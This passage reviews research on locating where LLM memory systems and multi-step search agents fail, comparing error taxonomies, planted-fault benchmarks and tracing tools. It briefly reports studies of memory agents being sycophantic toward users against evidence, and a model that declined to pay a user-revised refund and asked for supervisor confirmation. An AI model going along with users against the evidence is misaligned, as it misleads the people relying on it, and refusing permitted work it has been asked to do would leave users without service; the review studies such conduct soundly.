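To separate retrieval failures from use failures, Long and colleagues ran a plain embedding search over the original sessions for 300 questions. They recorded whether the search found the session with the evidence and whether the system under test had answered correctly. The search missed the session for 21 questions (7.0%) and found it for 279. Of those 279, the system had answered 59 correctly and 220 wrongly. The tenfold figure is the ratio of 220 to 21.

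Those 220 wrong answers came from the system that uses embedding search over raw text. Of the same 279 questions, the other twelve systems got between 193 (HippoRAG 2) and 246 (MIRIX, which has several memory agents) wrong. In an oracle test that placed the gold evidence directly in the prompt, GPT-4o mini correctly answered between 80.4% and 83.9% of the questions each system had failed.

These 300 questions seem harder than the full benchmark. The embedding-search system answered only 19.7% of them correctly, but it averaged 48.2% early in the history and 33.4% late on the full benchmark. Long and colleagues describe the tenfold ratio as directional because its size depends on the one search method they used.

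The bigger difficulty is that the search covered the original sessions, which most memory systems no longer have in that form. If Mem0 never saved a fact, or saved it and failed to return it, the separate search can still find the session where the user mentioned it. The question then counts as "reachable but wrong", which the paper treats as a failure to use evidence. For Mem0, that category contains 234 of the 279 questions, and the test doesn't show how many of them involved facts that Mem0's own store or search had lost.

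Finding a session is also much easier than finding the sentence in it that matters. In *EvalMem*'s test, plain embedding search found the exact evidence for 70.2% of LoCoMo questions, while the session search of Long and colleagues succeeded for 93.0% of theirs. The questions come from different datasets, so the figures are only loosely comparable, but some of the gap must come from the difference between finding a session and finding exact evidence. The embedding-search system stores the raw text, so it cannot have lost anything at writing, but it may have returned the wrong chunk of the right session.

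The three long-context models avoid these problems because they were given the whole history, yet they still answered 80% to 83% of the 279 questions wrong. The label is right for them, and their results show that use failures can dominate on hard questions about long histories. Removing the rest of the history in the oracle test fixed about 81% of these errors. But GPT-4o mini wrote the answers in that test, so part of the improvement may come from using a different model.

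### Two failures under each study's rules

Suppose a user mentions in March that they are allergic to cashews, but the memory system omits this from its summary of the conversation. In June the user asks which nut they have to avoid, and the system gives a wrong answer.

Suppose instead that the system saved the allergy. In June its search returns ten records, with the right one in eighth place behind others about nut recipes and a friend's peanut allergy. The model answers "peanuts". When it receives only the right record, it answers "cashews".

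| Failure | Yuan and colleagues | *EvalMem* | Long and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system never saved the fact | Retrieval failure | Encoding defect | Use failure, if their search finds the March session |
| The fact is eighth of ten, among near misses, and the model can answer from it alone | Use failure | Retrieval defect | Use failure, if their search finds the March session |

No row has the same label in every column. Yuan and colleagues passed only five records to the model, so a fact ranked eighth would have counted as a retrieval failure in their experiments. The table applies their rule to a system that passes ten. Garg and colleagues define a fact lost during summarising as a summary failure, but their judge checks the store first and, if it finds no trace of the fact, records a storage error. They would call the second case a reasoning error.

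For the unsaved allergy, *EvalMem*'s label is the useful one, because a developer who followed either of the other labels would work on the wrong part. The second case is harder to label, because either a better ranking or a less easily distracted model would probably fix it.

*EvalMem*'s oracle test assumes that a model that can answer from clean evidence did not fail at the answering step, so the LLM judge is instructed to place the fault earlier. But a model that does well with one relevant sentence may do badly with the same sentence among ten others, as the experiments on distracting passages showed. If the right record ranks second and makes up a quarter of the text, and the model ignores it, *EvalMem* finds no fault in the store, the search or the model, and the wrong answer gets no label. Its generation figure therefore leaves out many of the errors that the other two studies would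 call use failures.

*EvalMem*'s LoCoMo figures give an estimate of the size of this effect. The paper reports retrieval failures on 22.1% of questions and use failures on 6.5%, a ratio of more than three to one. Under the rule of Yuan and colleagues, the 8.1% of questions with low-ranked or diluted evidence would count as use failures instead of retrieval failures, and most of the 7.7% with encoding defects would count as retrieval failures. Retrieval failures would then be at most 21.7% and use failures at most 14.6%, a ratio of about three to two.

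Given the gold evidence, GPT-4o mini correctly answered about 178 of the 220 failures in Long and colleagues' sample. Under *EvalMem*'s rules, these answers would pass the generation check, so the failures would be attributed to the store or the search, or to no component. Long and colleagues take the same result as proof that the evidence was usable and went unused.

### What else differs between the studies

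Relabelling does not remove all of the disagreement, because the studies also use different questions and answering models. Most LoCoMo questions are about what someone said or did, and one or two records are often enough to answer them. Long and colleagues ask how a fact changed over months or include a mistake in the question, and both kinds of question require the model to do more once it has the evidence. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, which is newer than GPT-4o mini.

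The design of the store also affects where losses occur. Goyal and Ray tested notes and raw chunks with the same histories and models, and found that most of the loss occurred during writing when the store held notes and during search when it held raw chunks.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found a similar contrast between systems. It tests agents with memory for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user when the evidence points elsewhere. Across Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem, 61% to 62% of errors came after the search returned the relevant memory. On the task where a memory conflicts with other evidence, however, 74.1% of A-Mem's errors came after successful retrieval, while 95.7% of LightMem's were retrieval failures. Averaging over several systems can hide that each needs a different repair.

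The wording of a question can affect retrieval as much as the choice of system. *Keep It InMind* (2026) stores a fact, adds 38 sessions of other conversation, and then tests recall with two kinds of question. When asked directly, most systems recalled the fact almost perfectly, and A-Mem recalled it every time. When the question depended on the fact without mentioning it, the fact reached the model in 0.8% to 5.6% of runs with a small embedding model and 2.4% to 12.0% with a larger one. One system could state the user's tree-nut allergy when asked but then recommended macarons, which are made with almonds. A test with only direct questions would have found almost no retrieval failures in these systems.

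*Know It, Act on It* (2026) examines 722 cases in Mem0 where the agent could state a preference when asked but did not act on it. It sorts them with two oracle tests. The agent first receives the original piece of conversation, and if it then acts correctly, the case is a retrieval failure. If it does not, it receives the preference as a plain statement. If it now acts correctly, it had failed to understand the conversation. If it still does not, it could not apply the preference even when told it outright. The second test separates two kinds of use failure that the three larger studies mostly combine. Like *EvalMem*, though, the method counts any error that clean evidence fixes as a retrieval failure, even if the original search had returned the right record among others.

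### Agents that hold the right fact and do not act on it

In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) measured whether agents act on what they remember. Their agents handle customer support, IT operations and personal scheduling by calling tools, for example to issue a refund. A fact such as an agreed refund amount comes up in one session, and the agent needs it in a later one. In the hardest version, the user revises the amount between those sessions, and the agent has to use the latest one.

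Software checks that the needed value does not appear anywhere the agent could look outside its memory. Agents without memory scored 0% on these tasks in a pilot with GPT-4.1 mini, and at most 5% on the hardest version in the main experiment with three models. So when an agent with memory succeeds, the value nearly always came from that memory.

When GPT-4.1 mini used embedding search as its memory, the retrieved text contained the newest value in 55 of the hardest episodes. The agent used that value in 30 of them and ignored it in 25, or 45%. The sample is small, so the margin is wide, roughly 32% to 59%. With an earlier, simpler keyword search, the agent ignored the retrieved value 53% of the time.

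The true rate is probably a little lower, because the software looks for the exact value in the agent's tool calls and can miss one that the agent has reformatted. A person checked 100 episodes and disagreed with the software on seven, and in all seven the agent had used the value.

Under the rules of Yuan and colleagues, these 25 episodes are use failures, but the transcripts suggest that the store was partly responsible. Search returned the old and new amounts together without indicating which was current, and the agent sometimes picked the old one, averaged them or asked the user. On tasks that needed several facts, agents tended to act on the ones closest to the wording of the request and leave out the rest.

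Stores that replace old values largely avoided the problem. Across three models and three kinds of task, success on the revised facts ranged from 30% to 95% with embedding search, from 80% to 100% when a language model rewrote a running summary after each session, and from 70% to 100% with a store of facts that the system overwrites. In the pilot, combining the fact store with embedding search did worse than the fact store alone, because the search retrieved the old values. A developer could therefore reduce this use failure by changing how the system writes its memory. Murshed found much the same in tests with overwritten records, for questions about changing facts.

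Some of the agents' inaction was caution. When Mishra and Mishra gave Claude Opus 4.8 the full record of earlier sessions, it succeeded on 75% of the revised-refund tasks, while the three models in the main experiment all reached 100%. In the transcripts, it quoted the right amount but declined to pay, noting that the only evidence for the change was the user's word and asking for a supervisor to confirm. At a real support desk, that could well be the right response. Mishra and Mishra therefore recommend comparing each model's score on a memory system with its score with the full record.

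## Finding the first fault in multi-step search and long-running memory

Most of the systems described so far search once per question, so a needed fact can go missing at only a few points. An agent that searches several times writes each new query after reading the earlier results, so one bad result can change everything that follows. Suppose a user asks who is president of the country that set up a truth commission with Indonesia, and the first search returns a page that names the wrong country. The agent then searches for that country's president. If this second search works, the final answer will agree with the passage it returned, and the end of the run will contain no obvious mistake.

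The agent may also answer correctly despite a bad first result if a later search finds another page with the right country. A faulty step therefore doesn't always cause a wrong answer, and the step where an error becomes visible isn't always the step that caused it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report in *AgenTracer* that reasoning models were generally less than 10% accurate at naming the agent or step responsible for a failure in long records of agent systems.

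### Sound queries and misdirected queries

Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, diagnose a failed run by finding its first fault, then repair the run from that point instead of starting again. They use four error types:

- Format error: the answer is right but worded differently from the reference answer, such as "27 years old" for "27".
- Reasoning error: the agent retrieved enough evidence and drew the wrong conclusion from it.
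- Retriever error: the agent wrote a sound query, and the search didn't return the needed evidence.
- Search error: faulty reasoning led the agent to write a misdirected query.

In one reasoning error, the question was whether Pulandian District or Kaiyuan lies further south. The agent had passages placing Pulandian in the south of Liaoning province and Kaiyuan in its northeast, but it answered Kaiyuan.

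Retriever errors and search errors both leave the agent without the evidence it needs. Separating them was unnecessary for Leung and colleagues' classifier, because its pipeline searched with the user's question. In an agent they need different repairs, since a better search engine can't help if the agent is looking for the wrong thing. After a retriever error, Jiao and colleagues' system rewrites the failed query in at least three ways and retrieves more documents. After a search error, it makes a new plan and redoes the reasoning and the searches.

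To tell a retriever error from a search error, a diagnosing model checks where the names in each query came from. A query is valid if it is specific, looks for something the answer needs, and takes its names from the question or from text the agent has already retrieved. Jiao and colleagues call a query "poisoned" if it contains an invented name, depends on an unsupported assumption, pursues the wrong thing or is too vague. Suppose the agent has read that Indonesia set up its truth commission with East Timor. If it searches for East Timor's president and gets only pages about the country's geography, that is a retriever error. If the agent had instead read nothing about the commission and guessed that the partner was the Philippines, searching for the Philippine president would be a search error, even if the query were well worded.

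The check misses a query about the wrong country if a retrieved page gave that country, because the name does come from retrieved text. The rules also conflict when a run contains both poisoned and valid queries. In the main text, the earliest error determines the label. The detailed procedure assigns a retriever error if any valid query failed, and a search error only if every query was poisoned. A run with a poisoned first query and a valid but unsuccessful second one would get a different label under each rule.

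Jiao and colleagues trained small models to reproduce the diagnoses of a larger one, Qwen3.5-Plus. On 3,131 failed runs, the small models' error type matched the large model's 81.3% of the time. Agreement was 94.9% for format errors, 89.1% for retriever errors, 70.7% for reasoning errors and 62.0% for search errors. The large model is also given the correct answer and can be wrong, so these figures measure agreement with it more than accuracy.

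The exact label made only a small difference to the repair. When the two models disagreed on the label, repairing the run according to the larger model's label raised the success rate only from 17.2% to 19.8%. In 62% of these disagreements, the models had confused retriever errors with search errors, and repairing either one involves new queries.

Repairing from the first fault still fixed more failed runs than a complete rerun, 21.8% against 12.2%, with Qwen3 8B as the agent's model and a standard agent design. The comparison somewhat favours the repair method because, for format errors, it offers at least ten wordings of the answer and counts as successful if any one matches.

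### Planting a fault at a known step

When someone labels the step where a failure began, the label depends on their judgement. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) avoid this in *When Failures Propagate* by causing the failure themselves. Their benchmark, AgenticRAG-FP, takes a run that reached the right answer and corrupts one step. The agent then continues from there and can write new queries and run new searches. If the final answer is wrong, a diagnoser has to name the corrupted step.

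One set of experiments planted visible faults, such as empty search results, irrelevant documents, or a false or outdated claim added to the evidence. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, usually recovered. On three-step questions from MuSiQue, only 100 of 584 planted faults led to a wrong answer, and on the easier HotpotQA questions the agent recovered from at least 96% of the faults.

In a second set, the software changed one fact in an otherwise relevant passage. The agents, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, recovered from about 70% of these changes at steps one and two but only 27% at step three, where few or no searches remained to correct the error. Recovery was probably easier than in practice because the software changed only the agent's copy of the passage. A later search could find the original, whereas a false document in a real collection would keep appearing in search results.

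Pothuru and colleagues compared four diagnosers:

- The coverage method measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in each step's evidence and names the earliest step below a threshold.
- An LLM judge reads the whole record and names the earliest step that went wrong.
- Frozen repair searches again at one step, keeps all the other steps as they were, and asks for a new answer. If the answer is now right, it names that step.
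- Repair and rerun also searches again at one step, but lets the agent redo everything after it.

Pothuru and colleagues call the coverage method "Doctor-RAG", but it adapts only one idea from Jiao and colleagues and doesn't use the diagnosing model they trained. The table shows the share of failures for which each diagnoser identified the right step, with the number of failures in brackets.

| Diagnoser | Visible fault, step 1 (43) | Step 2 (36) | Step 3 (21) | Altered fact, step 1 (91) | Step 2 (51) | Step 3 (35) |
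|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LLM judge | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Frozen repair | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.59 | not tested |
| Repair and rerun | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.92 | 0.14 | not tested |

The coverage method scored 0.91 for visible faults at step one because it picked step one in 96 of the 100 failures. In a three-step question, the final answer normally appears only in the last step's evidence, so step one falls below the threshold even when nothing is wrong with it. A diagnoser that always picked step one would score 1.00 on faults at that step and 0.00 on faults at the other two. On a test with faults only at the first step, the coverage method would have scored far above the judge.

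The judge and frozen repair scored between 0.25 and 0.48 on visible faults at steps two and three, where guessing among three steps would score 0.33. They did better on altered facts. At step two, frozen repair was right in 30 of 51 cases and the judge in 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Repair and rerun was right in 7.

The order of the tests probably explains most of that low score. Both repair methods start with step one and stop at the first repair that gives the right answer. If the fault is at step two, the repair-and-rerun method first repeats the working search at step one, and the agent then redoes step two using the unaltered collection. This removes the planted fault and gives the right answer, so the method wrongly places the fault at step one.

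Frozen repair can also fail in the opposite direction. If a fault at step one made the agent search for the wrong country, correcting only that step leaves the later evidence about the wrong country in place, so the answer stays wrong. Repairing a later step may restore the answer, so the method selects that step instead of step one.

One test question asks for the president of the new country that set up a truth commission with Satyo Husodo's birth country. The original run found Indonesia, then East Timor, then Francisco Guterres. Pothuru and colleagues replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the second step's evidence, and the agent answered that the evidence didn't give the president's name. The coverage method and repair and rerun both selected step one as the first fault, the judge selected step three, and only frozen repair selected step two. A person's name in place of a country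 is a rather conspicuous fault, and a plausible wrong country might have produced a different result.

These experiments are small, and all four diagnosers see the correct answer. The failures at each step come from different questions, so the scores can't show that diagnosis gets harder with depth. Pothuru and colleagues allowed the repair methods only two attempts on altered facts, so the methods never tested step three in those runs. They also didn't resume any runs without planting a fault. The agent's output varies from run to run, so some failures may have had nothing to do with the planted fault.

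If a diagnoser can't reliably identify the single step where an error occurred, it could return several candidate steps. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* describes a method that returns a range of consecutive steps, with a statistical guarantee on how often such ranges contain the error. The system can then go back to before that range and try again.

### Recording how a memory changed

Repairing a step and continuing the run is practical when an agent has taken only three steps. In a memory system, the fault may be hundreds of messages before the question, and testing each possible fault would mean rebuilding the memory and replaying everything after it. Deng and colleagues therefore record what the system does as it runs and search the record afterwards.

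Tracing commands added to a memory system's code produce an execution graph. Each node is either an operation, such as a model call, a search or a merge, or a variable, such as a message, a stored record or a prompt. Links connect each operation to the variables it reads and produces. A developer can follow a user's message into a record, through each rewrite of that record, and on to the answer. The graphs average 2,263 nodes and 3,614 links.

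Deng and colleagues define the target of the search as the earliest decisive faulty operation. An operation qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. Its output is faulty.
2. Every operation that feeds into it, directly or indirectly, worked correctly.
3. If its output had been correct, and every later operation that depends on it had worked perfectly, the final answer would have been right.

If several operations qualify, the target is the one that ran first. In one example, Mem0 had a record that a user had bought a tennis racket at a sports store downtown. A later update replaced that text with a note that the user was working on their tennis with a new racket. When the system was asked where the racket came from, the store was no longer in memory, so the update was the decisive fault.

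The third condition is hypothetical, since nobody reruns the system to check it. It also assumes that one correction would be enough. If a question needs two facts and the system lost each in a different operation, no single operation meets the condition. Deng and colleagues propose looking for the smallest set of faults in such cases but haven't implemented this. EvalMem's separate checks can already give one answer several labels, though they don't identify which operation was at fault.

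### What 230 failures contained

To build the MemTraceBench test set, Deng and colleagues ran four systems on three sets of long conversations. One system kept the most recent 32,000 tokens of conversation in the prompt, and the others were a plain RAG system, Mem0 and EverMemOS. Annotators went through the wrong answers in random order until they had 40 failures caused by each system, 160 in all.

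| Error type | What went wrong | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation error | The benchmark's answer is wrong, or its evidence doesn't support it | 67 of 230 cases |
| Judge error | The LLM judge rejected an acceptable answer | 3 of 230 cases |
| Extraction error | The fact never entered any record | None in RAG, very few in EverMemOS |
| Update error | A rewrite removed or weakened a stored fact | With extraction errors, a frequent source in Mem0 and the long-prompt system |
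| Deletion error | The system deleted the record | None |
| Retrieval error | The fact was stored, but the search didn't deliver it | Frequent in RAG, Mem0 and EverMemOS |
| Response error | The model had all the evidence and answered wrongly | Found in all four systems |

The benchmark or its grader was therefore at fault in 70 of the 230 cases, or 30%. For example, one question asks how many games John has mentioned winning. The reference answer is six, but the listed evidence contains only five. Studies that assign every wrong answer to some part of the system will count such cases as system failures unless someone removes them first. The totals for the 160 system failures don't estimate how common each type of failure is in general, because each system contributed exactly 40.

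Three annotators labelled each case and discussed any where no label had a majority. Before discussion, pairs of annotators disagreed on 3% to 46% of their labels. The labelling software could show an automatic guess at the error type and the operation. Deng and colleagues told annotators to treat the guess as guidance, but it may still have biased some labels in its favour.

### How well software finds the operation

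Deng and colleagues' tracing method, MemTrace, first searches the conversation for the messages most similar to the question and the correct answer combined. A model then inspects the operations that handled those messages. If an operation worked correctly, the model follows its output to the next one, until it finds the fault. A second version drops the links between operations and lets the model search the text of all the operations by keyword. A third method puts the latest 600,000 tokens of the log into one prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent on the 160 failures, with GPT-5.4 as the diagnosing model.

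| Method | Right error type | Right operation |
|---|---|---|
| Log in one prompt | 51.9 | 18.8 |
| Following the graph | 54.4 | 38.1 |
| Keyword search over operations | 53.8 | 46.3 |

The three methods name the error type almost equally well but differ widely in how often they find the faulty operation. Retrieval and response errors happen near the end of a run, so a model that reads only the end of the log can often name the type. A developer needs to know the operation to repair the system, and even the best method missed it more than half the time.

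The best method depends on the system. Keyword search found the faulty operation in 87.5% of the RAG failures, where the fault can only be in the search or the answer. In Mem0 it found 55.0%, slightly less than the graph method's 59.2%, and both methods found 20% or less in the long-prompt system. On the 120 failures from the other three systems, the graph method found the faulty operation 44.2% of the time, and 58.3% when Deng and colleagues told the model which messages contained the evidence and described how the system worked.

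Diagnoses of this quality can still be useful for repairs. Deng and colleagues used them to rewrite Mem0's prompts over three rounds, changing only the prompts involved in the operation that the tracer had flagged. Accuracy on seven held-out conversations rose from 59.08% to 66.70%. Without the diagnoses, the same rewriting procedure lowered accuracy to 44.73%. This baseline was weaker than it needed to be, because the rewriting model received only the answering step and had to revise all three prompts at once. The result shows that undirected rewriting can do harm, but rewriting the prompts for randomly chosen operations would have been a better baseline for measuring what the tracing added.

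### Planted memory errors and harmless edits

Jiang and colleagues replay conversations, which lets them measure what an error does after it enters memory. They divide failures into nine types. A system can omit a fact when writing to memory, distort it, lose a detail that appeared only in an image, or misdescribe the image. An update can lose a fact. The search can miss the evidence or return it along with distracting records. The model can misreason, or invent an answer about something the conversation never covered.

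The researchers planted the seven error types that arise before the model answers. Each test starts with a question that the system answered correctly using a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. For errors in writing and updating, they altered the records that held the evidence and reran the rest of the conversation. Model outputs vary between replays, so an answer can change for reasons unrelated to the error. They therefore also ran a matched replay in which they only reordered the sentences in the same records. For distraction, they promoted the two most similar records from below the search cutoff, and in the matched run they promoted the two least similar.

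| Planted error | Cases | Wrong after the error | Wrong after the matched edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 130 | 28% | 3% |
| Distortion | 133 | 45% | 2% |
| Fact lost from an image | 12 | 50% | 0% |
| Image misdescribed | 12 | 33% | 0% |
| Fact lost in an update | 11 | 45% | 0% |
| Evidence missed by the search | 289 | 45% | no matched edit |
| Distracting records | 320 | 8% | 8% |

As a further check, the researchers restored only the missing or altered fact and asked again, which corrected 209 of 267 wrong answers. Another 55 were chance changes or also occurred after the matched edit, so without these checks a fifth of the wrong answers would have been wrongly attributed to the planted errors. AgenticRAG-FP has no such controls.

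Distortions did more damage than omissions, and in 97% of the wrong answers they caused, the model quoted the altered record as evidence. Distortions raised the failure rate by 68 points when no other record held the fact and by 10 points when one did. The distracting records caused no measurable harm, perhaps because Jiang and colleagues used whatever records fell just below the cutoff, whereas Amiraz and colleagues chose passages for how misleading they were.

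### Diagnosis without the correct answer

With Jiang and colleagues' tool, MemDoctor, the model that built the memory looks for its own errors without seeing the correct answer. It lists up to four facts that the question needs and looks for each in the retrieved records. If a fact is missing, the model searches lower in the ranking and then in earlier versions of the records. A fact found below the cutoff indicates a search error, and one found only in an earlier version indicates an update error. If the model finds the fact in neither place, it concludes that the system never wrote the fact correctly. The software accepts a reported location only if it can find the fact there.

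On 247 failures caused by planted errors, the model named the right stage in 67% of cases and recovered the right answer in 62%. It had up to five attempts and received feedback on whether each answer was correct. The 67% isn't comparable with Deng and colleagues' 46%, because MemDoctor chooses among four stages, while their tracer chooses among hundreds or thousands of operations. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, as Naveed and colleagues found with coding agents that read pipeline logs.

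Distortions were the hardest to diagnose. If the user said "peanuts" and every version of the record says "cashews", the record and the answer agree, so no check inside the memory can reveal the mistake. When the software didn't flag the answer as wrong, the model found no error in two-thirds of these cases. When the software did flag it, the model mostly attributed the error to the answering step. Checking the original conversation would reveal the mistake, but MemDoctor does this only after attributing the error to the writing step.

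Questions that need a sum or a count cause a different mistake. In 81% of MemDoctor's failures on such questions in one benchmark, the model listed the total as the fact it needed. No record contains the total, so in 18 of 22 cases the model wrongly diagnosed a failure to store it, when it should have looked for the separate items.

In ordinary use, the tool has no labels showing which answers are wrong, so it checks all of them. On 1,711 questions about conversations with images, a version with 4 billion parameters raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%. It corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but made 44 of 1,244 right answers wrong. Some of those 44 were correct refusals, which the model replaced with an answer after further searching.
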